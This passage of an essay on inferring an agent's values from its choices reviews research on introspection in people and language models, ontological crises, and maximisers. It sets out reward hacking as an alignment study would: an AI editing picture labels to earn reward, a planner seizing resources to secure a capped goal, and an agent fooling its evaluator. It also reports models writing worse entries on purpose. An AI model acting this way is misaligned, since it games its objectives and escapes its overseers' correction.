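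Habits are a harder case for Cushman than instincts. A person's habits and her reasoning learn from the same experiences and rewards, so it isn't obvious what her reasoning could gain from her habits. But her habits may reflect experiences that she has forgotten or never paid attention to. Habits and reasoning also estimate value differently. Habit learning strengthens actions after they lead to a good result, while planning simulates the future and can easily miss a promising course of action. Cushman's example is a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving. When she explains this as an attempt to win the point while her opponent is off balance, she gains a subgoal that she can use in planning a match.

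The tennis player already wanted to win points, so she has learned only about a means to that end. If she put "get to the net" into her utility function as valuable in itself, she would make the same mistake as the algorithm that inferred that Miriam enjoyed vaccinations. Cushman's account explains how habits can improve planning, but it doesn't give her a way to tell subgoals from ends.

Cushman thinks that inventing reasons approximates Bayesian inference. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one. The beliefs that snakes bite and that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her recoil equally well, so if she thought the first was a million times more likely beforehand, she will still think so afterwards. Her prior beliefs therefore determine which explanation she adopts. This works well for snakes, but the schoolteacher, whose habit fits several purposes equally well,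 will likewise adopt whichever purpose she already found most plausible. She may settle on participation only because teachers are supposed to want it.

There is good evidence that people adopt desires they have invented. In one experiment that Cushman describes, researchers tricked participants into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Participants who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. In related experiments, people who chose between two things they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, were more likely to choose the same thing again later. This suggests that people's preferences change, not just how they describe them.

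The holiday experiment also shows a weakness in Cushman's proposal, because the participants drew a lesson even though they had made no choice and so had no instinct or habit to learn from. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes misleads people but argues that it helps on average, because natural selection, reinforcement and cultural evolution have shaped the behaviour they learn from. A commentary, *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), calls the proposal intriguing but overreaching. It argues that whether rationalization helps depends on the domain, and that it is unlikely to help in many important ones. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, challenges the evidence for rationalization.

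Cushman also measures usefulness by biological fitness. A desire, such as a taste for revenge, can promote fitness even if the person would not endorse it on reflection. So someone who wants to know what she values needs more than his argument, even if he is right about the average.

### How well people know their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave a pessimistic account of self-knowledge that is still influential. In Cushman's summary, they claimed that people are often unaware of what causes their behaviour and explain it with everyday theories of cause and effect. They also claimed that when people name the right cause, they have usually inferred it rather than observed it in themselves.

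In experiments on choice blindness, a researcher secretly swaps the option a participant chose for one they rejected, then asks why they chose it. Many participants don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made. This shows that people can produce a convincing explanation without any access to the cause, but not how often their explanations are wrong when nobody has tricked them.

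Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can report how they make choices. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, which for homes included size and kitchen quality. Participants in the film study then had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence. Afterwards, everyone reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts. The researchers estimated the true weights and shortcuts by fitting models to the choices.

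They then calculated, for each participant, the correlation between the reported and the fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, and most of them earned a perfect score by naming it. Excluding the single-attribute participants lowers the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

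These figures surprised decision scientists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty's predictions were less accurate than graduate students'.

Participants could still have produced a high correlation by looking back over their choices and inferring what they must care about, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. For homes, the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films they explained five times as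 much. Observers who resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and sex did no better than the others, which makes it less likely that participants relied on theories about people like themselves.

The schoolteacher therefore probably knows something about her choices that a visitor watching her teach couldn't work out. But the experiment favoured self-knowledge, because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and asked them about it soon after. The teacher formed her habit over years, while paying attention to her pupils rather than to how she chose.

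People were also less accurate about the details that a planner would need most. In the film study, the average correlation fell to 0.42 for each participant's three most important attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the others.

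### Training language models on choices alone

Researchers have to estimate a person's true weights from choices, but they can train a language model to follow weights they choose. In a simple version of this, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, without any text describing the tendency (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025). The models could then report whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse.

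In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report something more detailed. They invented 100 characters who each chose between options of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options had five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. To work out which option a character would choose, the researchers put the attributes on a common scale, multiplied each by its weight and added up the results.

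Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −80, and two flats differ only in these features. Flat A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, for a total of 54 − 40 = 14. Flat B scores 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 18 − 8 = 10, so Macbeth chooses flat A.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character, or 5,000 in total. The training data did not include the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer small flats as large ones.

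The researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used those choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't see its earlier choices and didn't state a choice while reporting. They also asked the original, untrained models the same questions to check how accurate guesses could be.

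| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the learned weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the reports. The reports therefore contained some information about the models' new preferences, but a planner that relied on the reports would often misjudge a trade-off.

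In the second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report more accurately. They trained them on the target weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. This raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, so the learned weights now accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. The weights a model had actually learned would have been more accurate training answers than the target weights, but they probably differed from the targets in the direction of common sense. The researchers didn't want a model to succeed merely by learning to report that difference.

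The third experiment tested whether the models could report preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and gave no examples of what these characters liked, so the models had to choose based on what they already assumed. The correlation between the weights behind these choices and the weights the models reported was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on reports about the original characters raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70, so the training also improved reports of preferences it hadn't covered.

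This third result is the closest of the three to the schoolteacher's situation, but it is harder to rule out common sense as the explanation. General knowledge that most shoppers like cheap cereal could lead a model both to choose cheap cereal for Jean Valjean and to report that price matters to him. One could test this by asking a different model to predict the weights, much as Morris and colleagues used observers. Also, a model's assumptions about a character in a novel may have little to do with anything the model values.

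Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Training on choices may have given a model two separate dispositions, one to choose as Macbeth would and another to state numbers that happen to match those choices. The same doubt applies to Betley's risk-seeking models. Accurate reports can't show whether a model introspects, because a model with two separate dispositions would also report accurately.

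### Where a preference is stored

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to determine whether a model's reports are introspective by looking at the network. They count a report as introspection only if it is both faithful and grounded. A report is faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the process behind the model's choices also causes the report.

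The researchers repeated the training with Qwen3, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between its choices and the target weights, but accurate reporting was much rarer. When the researchers trained all the layers of each model, only the largest began to recover the moderate accuracy it had shown before training. That earlier accuracy probably came from common sense guiding both its choices and its reports. After training, the reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the researchers can only speculate about why.

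Even the largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report. The researchers compared two copies of a tuned version, saved at different points in its training:

| Saved copy | Choices and target weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model was trained only on more choices, not on describing them. Karmiloff-Smith described a similar order in children, who redescribe a skill after mastering it.

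To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at where in the network the preferences were. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of those before it. The training had left the original model unchanged and added a small adapter to each layer, and these adapters held everything the model had learned about the characters. The researchers removed the adapters from successive layers to see which ones the choices and reports depended on. In the later copy, the important adapters were five or six layers nearer the start.

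The researchers suggest that a model can state a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the mechanism that puts information into words to use it. If that mechanism is in layer 38 of a 64-layer network, a preference that enters at layer 49 can still affect whether the model answers "A" or "B", but it enters too late for the model to put it into words.

The researchers tested whether a model reports its preferences better when it is forced to store them in early layers. They used the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, which was too small to report its preferences accurately after ordinary training. When they allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers to change, its reports became much more accurate. This might have happened because there was less to train, so they also tried changing only later layers. The reports were then at chance or worse.

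In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether choices and reports used the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a new small adapter on each copy of the large model to teach it about the character, using the same data for both copies. Both copies chose well, but only the later one reported well. The researchers then used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the new adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports.

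In the later copy, layer 38 contributed most to both choices and reports. In the earlier copy, layer 38 also contributed most to reports, but layer 49 contributed most to choices. The average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 in the later copy and 0.08 in the earlier one, where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions. As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task this restored. Restoring the same amount took 8 to 12 times as many parts in the earlier copy as in the later one.

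This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, because it makes two unrelated dispositions less likely. But the method can't yet confirm that an individual report is grounded. Some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores, and the researchers suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. Within a single model, the similarity score only weakly predicted which characters' preferences the model would report accurately, with a correlation of 0.20.

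Some of the pattern may also be specific to Qwen3. In Gemma 4, another family of open models, only the model with 31 billion parameters reported its preferences accurately, and its reports didn't lag behind its choices. In each run, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. However, the model that reported well did store its preferences in early layers.

The delay in Qwen3 also largely disappeared when the researchers let the model reason in writing before answering, although they tried this on only one training run. This fits their explanation, because the model processes its own written words from the first layer up, which lets the output of a late layer reach an early one. But the model might also have generated hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, as Ruthenis's camper does with her imagined forests. That would be a good way for an agent to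 learn about its habits, but it would not show that the agent has direct access to them.

As with the corridor robot's memory cell, being able to read off a preference doesn't show that a planner can use it. A model that correctly reports Macbeth's weight for ceiling height might not use that weight when asked to design a flat for him. Neither study tested this, though doing so would show whether the preference had become available for planning as well as for answering questions about weights.

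### Letting people correct the reconstruction

Someone who can't list her values unprompted may still recognise a good description of them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that infers a person's preferences from her choices, puts them into words and lets her change them.

Any two options differ in countless ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and nothing in a standard statistical model rules that out as the reason. The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and then condense them into a short list of dimensions. The ten dimensions for films included emotional depth and action intensity, and those for moral dilemmas included social harmony and privacy. The system then looked for each person's preferences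 only along these dimensions.

About 450 people made 20 choices between films, and another 450 made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas. Restricting the system to the named dimensions, rather than to the same number of random ones, improved its predictions of unseen choices by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

Some participants also saw three of the system's inferences after each choice, such as that they liked emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference. Another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers compared predictions with and without these edits, and asked participants which of two profiles described them better:

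| Choices and type of edit | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Average preference for the profile with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, change strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The last column comes from a six-point scale on which positive numbers favour the profile with the edits. In three of the four groups, the edits made predictions more accurate, so people knew something about their preferences that the system hadn't learned from 20 choices. The edits helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and less as it got more. Asking people may therefore help with values they rarely act on.

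In the study in the third row, people who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the profile with their edits, but the edits didn't improve the predictions. The comparison isn't perfect, because participants judged profiles made with the original settings, and the researchers later chose better settings for the accuracy test. Even so, a person's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what she will do.

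Perhaps those participants were describing the viewers they would like to be. Someone might remove "loves action films" because she wishes she watched more documentaries, and then pick the action film again. If the aim is to predict her choices, her edit is a mistake. On Pope's view, which ties values to what a person endorses, the edit may be closer to her values than the choice is. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, but a planner would need to know, because it would recommend the action film under the first reading and the documentary under the second.

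### Preferences that are not weighted sums

In the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues and by Atkinson and colleagues, the researchers wrote a linear utility function for each character before training began. The experiments show that a network can learn such a function from choices and can sometimes come to report it. They leave open whether any such function underlies the values that an agent learns in the ordinary way.

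The experiment with Jean Valjean's cereal doesn't fill this gap, although nobody wrote his preferences. The researchers estimated his weights with logistic regression, which returns a weight for every attribute no matter what produced the choices. These weights can be misleading. For example, the weighted sum that best fits the schoolteacher's cyclic choices between group work, a lecture and a worksheet gives equal weight to participation, the syllabus and calm. Every plan then scores the same, so the model predicts each of her choices no better than a coin toss.

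The teacher could give a completely accurate account of her choices by saying which habit she applies to which pair of plans. The researcher's method couldn't show that her account was accurate, because it compares what she reports with weights that don't describe her. A low correlation between reported and fitted weights can therefore mean either that the agent doesn't know its own preferences or that those preferences don't have the form the researcher assumed.

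Morris and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing which of several ways of choosing best fit each person. The full weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of their participants. They think earlier studies underestimated self-knowledge partly by assuming that everyone used the full weighted sum. The other 60 per cent may still have utility functions, since someone who looks only at the size of a home still ranks homes consistently. But the result suggests that people simplify even when a table shows them all the attributes.

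Listing the attributes also made reporting easier. Participants had to say how much size or traffic had mattered, and they knew the answer was among the nine items in front of them. A teacher examining her own habit has no such list. If she has never thought of "ending awkward silences" as a reason for asking a question, she can't give it a weight, even if she would have rated it accurately on a questionnaire. The system that Wojtowicz and colleagues built could suggest this reason to her, but only if the language model that wrote the reasons had included it.

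## What happens when a planner pursues the reconstructed function

A utility function that predicts someone's choices well can still lead a planner to an option she would hate. Her choices test the function only on the options she had, but the planner picks whatever scores highest, which may be an option she never faced.

### Options outside the fitted range

Suppose a researcher fits a formula to the choices of a woman who has viewed many flats. The formula gives each flat 1 point for every 10 square metres, plus twice her 0-to-10 rating of how quiet it is. It predicts all her choices, but none of the flats she viewed was larger than 150 square metres. Above that size she no longer prefers larger flats, because she has no use for more rooms.

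| Flat | Fitted formula | Her heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 150 square metres, quiet 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 square metres, quiet 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 square metres, quiet 0 | 100 | 15 |

A planner using the formula would put her in the third flat, perhaps a converted factory beside a motorway. More choices between ordinary flats wouldn't correct the formula, because it matches her heuristic exactly up to 150 square metres. A formula that deducts points for each extra room to clean above 150 square metres would fit her record equally well.

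Searching makes the error much more likely to matter, because the planner picks the listing that the formula gets most wrong. If one listing in a thousand is larger than 150 square metres, the formula is right about the other 999. But no flat in the old range can score more than 35, so any flat over 350 square metres scores higher than all of them, however noisy it is.

Random errors cause a milder version of this problem, known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose a planner's options are all equally good, and its estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it will overrate its choice by about 0.8 points on average when it has three options, 3.2 when it has a thousand and 4.9 when it has a million. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, whereas the error about size grows as fast as the planner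 can find bigger flats. The planner could compensate for random errors by marking down high estimates, but it would need to know how its errors are distributed, and a wide search will also find the cases where it is mistaken about that.

The formula also leaves out any feature that never varied among the flats she viewed. Every flat had a roof, so none of her choices depended on having one, and the formula gives no points for it. This is harmless while the planner only picks from listings, but a planner that could commission a building might leave the roof off to pay for more floor space. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that reducing complex requirements to a simple measure of value always leaves out a great many unstated constraints, which exposes the system to severe side effects.

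De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting the rest of someone's values from a limited sample of behaviour the "value generalization problem". Knowing the purpose of a habit would help. If the woman worked out that she wants enough room for her furniture and her guests, she could tell that 1,000 square metres is no better than 150. A contextual goal can therefore extend to new cases better than a curve fitted to old ones, provided she has identified the right goal.

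### Whether values need a score to maximise

Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to turn values into a score at all. He describes a liking for sweets as thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for a sweet on seeing one, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. Someone who stopped salivating at the word would still like sweets in the ordinary sense. These tendencies don't assign a number to every possible future, so Turner calls maximising them a type error, an operation applied to the wrong kind of thing. A maximiser needs a score that is right for every plan it could find, while a tendency that guides planning only has to work well enough in the situations the agent gets into.

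Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to find the plan that his mother would rate most highly, so he benefits from any plan that fools her. The other cares about working hard. When his friends start discussing a video game, he predicts that he will daydream about it in maths, and he finds an excuse to walk away. He predicts consequences and sets a subgoal, but he never searches for the plan with the highest rating. He can also predict that some trains of thought would mislead him, and avoid them. Turner accepts that someone who controlled what this child saw could still fool him.

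Turner sketched a program for an agent of this kind that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, proposes five changes, accepts the first that increases the number of diamonds it predicts, and repeats this until no change helps. A critic asked why this didn't count as optimising the output of an evaluator. The critic granted one difference, that an agent that wanted high outputs for their own sake would look for ways to trick its evaluator, whereas this one would reject such a plan.

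If Turner's program used the fitted formula, it could start with a flat of 150 square metres and accept every change that added space until it reached the factory, without trying to trick anything. If it used the woman's original heuristic, space beyond 150 square metres would bring no improvement, so it would look for quiet instead. The protection comes from using the heuristic to guide the search, so replacing the heuristic with the formula removes that protection.

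Ruthenis doubts that an agent can avoid maximising by settling for a plan that is good enough. As its planner becomes more capable, extremely good plans take hardly any effort to find, so even its first idea might be close to the best possible. He also suspects that people settle for less mainly because thinking takes effort. If they had a machine that could answer any question, he says, they would keep asking it for the best plan. Another reader of Turner's argument points out that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safer, because safety depends on how the agent comes up with those plans.

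We can test both views on Ruthenis's own example of a limited desire, a heuristic that gets no stronger after a thousand ice creams. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of ice creams it has, up to 1,000, and each supplier it pays has a 99 per cent chance of delivering 1,000 and otherwise delivers none.

| Suppliers paid | Chance of having at least 1,000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 990 |
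| 2 | 99.99% | 999.9 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 999.999 |

The agent has no use for 3,000 ice creams, but a maximiser would still order that many to be more certain of getting 1,000. It could then buy spare freezers and hire guards. Ruthenis similarly suggests that an agent with a capped desire would maximise its chance of reaching the cap, or the time it spends there.

How far the agent goes depends on what else it values. A third supplier adds only about 0.1 to its expected utility, so the agent would stop at two if paying another supplier reduced its utility from other things by more than that. But the agent loses no utility when it uses up something its utility function leaves out, so it would use up any amount of such a thing for a tiny gain in certainty.

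An agent that accepted any plan with an expected utility of at least 950 could stop at one supplier or take over a dairy, since both plans would pass. A person would think of the supplier first, and Turner's argument relies on agents that come up with plans in roughly this way. Ruthenis has in mind a planner strong enough to think of the dairy just as easily.

Turner and Ruthenis also interpret the cap differently. For Turner, the desire stops influencing the agent at 1,000 ice creams, so nothing pushes the agent to guard them unless it separately dislikes losing things. Ruthenis's planner takes the same lack of influence as a sign that the agent has reached the best possible state and should secure it. The heuristic's record fits both interpretations if the agent has never owned 1,000 ice creams. Turner's argument is therefore a reason not to give the reconstructed function to a maximiser,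 but it doesn't make the function any safer if a maximiser already has it.

### What the function refers to

The woman wants a quiet flat, but her ratings are only estimates of how quiet each flat is. She based each rating on a single visit, always on a weekday afternoon, so a planner that maximised her ratings could choose a flat above a nightclub.

John Wentworth, a researcher in alignment, calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he points out that people's values mostly concern latent variables, which are things that they infer rather than observe. For example, people infer that a friend is happy from her face and voice, but they want her to be happy and not merely to look it. They may also care about strangers they will never hear of. An agent with such values chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

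E_M[ u(Z) | a ]

Here Z is the latent variables, u is the utility function, and M is the agent's world model, which it uses to calculate the expectation. The variables in Z are part of M, so u may have no meaning without M. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and it isn't clear what an assistant who knows there are no ghosts should do for her.

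A planner that keeps the agent's world model will inherit its mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the agent values. Wentworth thinks a better model can still contain some of them. For example, even an alien would find the concept of a tree useful, because trees grow all over the Earth and examining one reveals something about the others.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She gives a low rank to one where mass graves are in the news, but doesn't notice a genocide in another because none of the pictures show it. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank those, but then she would have to predict their effects herself. She might also lack the concepts to understand some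 actions, as a premodern thinker would have with genetic engineering.

An overview called *Values* notes that any two agents in the same world will typically have different world models, so an AI that serves people always faces this problem. It also arises within a single agent that learns. The schoolteacher might write her utility function in terms of "bright" and "slow" pupils and later decide that there are no such types, only pupils who have or haven't met an idea before. Those terms would then refer to nothing in her new world model.

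A reader who endorses Wentworth's account adds that no outside rule can settle how to carry values over from one model to another, because the right way depends on the agent's preferences. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might stop caring about them, or start caring about how the living remember the dead. If this is right, the reconstruction must also include how the agent revises its values.

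### When the world model changes

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new world model in which its utility function is no longer well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers avoiding such crises by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world itself. The readings are only a proxy for it, and the agent might manipulate them.

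De Blanc instead translates the function. If U gives a utility to each state of the old model, and a map φ turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, then

U′(s) = U(φ(s))

gives a utility to each state *s* of the new model. The map may be uncertain, in which case φ(s) is a set of probabilities over old states and U′ is the average utility.

To find φ, De Blanc also looks for a second map, ψ, from the old model back to the new one. The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. For example, an agent could translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of moving left, and translate the answer back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent would see should also match. De Blanc looks for the maps that minimize the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler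 divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result from ten runs matched the new end squares with the old ones, and the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the new middle square almost equally between those two. The agent's utility is therefore still 1 on the rightmost square and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

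A goal of standing on the third of the four squares would have been harder to translate. The same map would give the fourth of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That could be sensible if the agent wanted to be near the right end without reaching it. But if it wanted that square because there was a window beside it, the right answer would depend on where the window is, which isn't included in the map.

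The method uses only how states behave and what the agent sees in them. Suppose the new model distinguishes two states that look the same and lead to the same results, such as a pupil who understands and a pupil who pretends perfectly. Swapping them doesn't change the mismatch, so the method can't assign the value of understanding to only one of them. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. The program also found several solutions that no small change could improve, so a less lucky set of starting points might have translated the goal differently.

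In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis approaches the problem through the structure of the agent's concepts and describes two extreme cases. In an ontology expansion, something the agent values turns out to consist of parts. He thinks this changes little, because the whole still exists and the agent can still care about it. After learning about gut bacteria, people still care whether a friend is happy, not how her bacteria are arranged. In an ontology break, the valued thing turns out not to exist, and the agent has to trace the value back to the goals it came from. For example, someone who loses her faith might realise that she had wanted a higher purpose or a place in a community, and look for those elsewhere.

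Most cases fall between the two. People who stop believing in souls may transfer their concern to minds, perhaps with some anguish. New parts can also trigger values that had nothing to do with the whole, as when someone finds certain patterns of bacteria beautiful. Ruthenis considers an agent whose heuristics are all about things that don't exist, but thinks this is unlikely because some of its heuristics would probably concern its own mental actions, whose existence it can hardly doubt.

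Expansion may be harder than he suggests once a planner can control the parts of a concept separately. The woman might learn that quiet consists of low average volume and no sudden noises. In the flats she viewed, these always went together, so she never had to decide how much each mattered. A planner could find a flat that is almost silent except for a goods train at four every morning. Her new model still includes quiet, but she now has to decide which combination of its parts she meant.

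### Extending a concept

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" when they are extended to the new situation. He puts all such cases on one scale, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in one's whole picture of the world.

Some concepts have only one natural successor. Physicists had to revise their concept of energy when they accepted relativity, but the old and new concepts are clearly continuous. Temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. In morality, Armstrong sees a fairly direct path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote it did not intend that.

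Armstrong illustrates the danger with an AI that gets its reward from pictures. Smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have "sad", so the AI has no need to distinguish the faces from the words. Then it learns to edit the words, and it can produce unhappy faces labelled "happy". Armstrong proposes that when an AI discovers that two features can vary independently, it should generate several candidates for what its reward was about, which here would be the face and the word.

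Listing the candidates can be difficult because a program may use features that people wouldn't consider. Armstrong describes a task in which each picture shows either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also sort the pictures by the upper left curve of the top digit, or by hundreds of other fragments. Unlabeled pictures can narrow the list. If the program sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits vary separately and that the fragments of each digit stay together. These pictures help identify which distinctions to consider, but not which one the reward was meant to follow.

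This could help the woman with the flats. When her planner finds the 1,000-square-metre factory, it can notice that the size is outside the old range and consider both the original formula and a version that stops counting space at 150 square metres. The small quiet flat scores 30 on both, while the factory scores 100 on the original and 15 on the capped version. A cautious planner that compared the lowest scores would choose the quiet flat, and it could ask her about the factory. But it would be safe only if the formulas it considered included the right one or one close to it.

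Armstrong says that no theory shows either that concept extrapolation can succeed or that it must fail. His mathematical framework is so general that he can easily construct examples of success and of failure. Extrapolation can fail when there are too many candidates and the consequences of choosing the wrong one would be too severe.

His main reason for hope is a belief he says he hasn't proved. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits its training is that the goal is the videos themselves, which would lead it to fill the universe with videos. But an AI with a good world model should also find the hypothesis that the goal is the happiness of the real people in the videos, because this is much simpler than hypotheses linking the videos to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out the first hypothesis, the second might be the next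 best. Even then, the concept of "happy people" would need to be extended to situations that no video contained.

### Whether trained systems have a replaceable goal

All these dangers depend on the planner pursuing whatever function it receives, as Ruthenis's would. Experiments can partly answer whether training produces such a planner, and the best evidence comes from small networks that play Sokoban.

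In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game without being given a world model or a search procedure. The network runs the same layers several times before each move.

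The researchers trained probes to read the network's plans from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together the predictions formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

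Researchers tested whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never use. When they altered the last layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6 per cent. With random alterations of a similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

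*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network plans. The network stores its future moves in particular channels of its internal state, with separate channels for each direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the 37 remaining channels. The weights that connect the path channels extend a route one square at a time, so they contain part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and delete its last few steps so that another route can replace it. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks that they had trained separately.

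These results make it hard to argue that a network trained only by reward must consist of fixed reactions. They also somewhat support the critic who told Ruthenis that planning is just heuristics running repeatedly, with no separate planner. In the Sokoban network, the same weights encode how moves work and carry out the search, and each round of computation starts from the results of the last.

Neither experiment shows a replaceable goal. The researchers changed the agent's route, but it was still trying to get the boxes onto the targets. Its search starts partly from the targets because some of its weights respond to how targets look. Someone who wanted it to push boxes into corners could try to make it perceive corners as targets, but that would give it a false belief instead of a new goal. Nobody has found anything like the corridor robot's memory cell in the Sokoban network, so there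 is no obvious place to put a reconstructed utility function. A designer could extract the network's knowledge of moves and use it in a separate planner, but that planner would come from the designer rather than the network.

Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another small game and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Unlike with the Sokoban network, people can easily give a language model a new task in words, but the model's other tendencies remain. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, for instance, models wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful, even though their task was to win.

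Even people may not have a general planner. One writer argues that human planning is mostly a collection of separate habits that people learn from each other. Someone who orders a cake a week in advance seems to be using a model of the world to reach a distant goal. On this view, she vividly imagines only eating the cake, and she has picked up from other people the idea that ordering food makes it arrive. Likewise, many pupils start comparing universities near the end of school because that is what people their age do. The writer doubts that anyone could learn such behaviour from its results, because the reward comes so long after the action. Instead, people copied those who seemed successful, and over thousands of years this copying made their habits look goal-directed.

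The writer relies mainly on introspection and admits to knowing little about the relevant fields. The theory also doesn't easily explain plans that nobody could have copied, such as how to get a particular piano up a particular staircase. People may learn the general method of planning from others and still use a world model to fill in the steps. A fair test would be to give people a long problem unlike anything in their culture and see whether they could plan for it.

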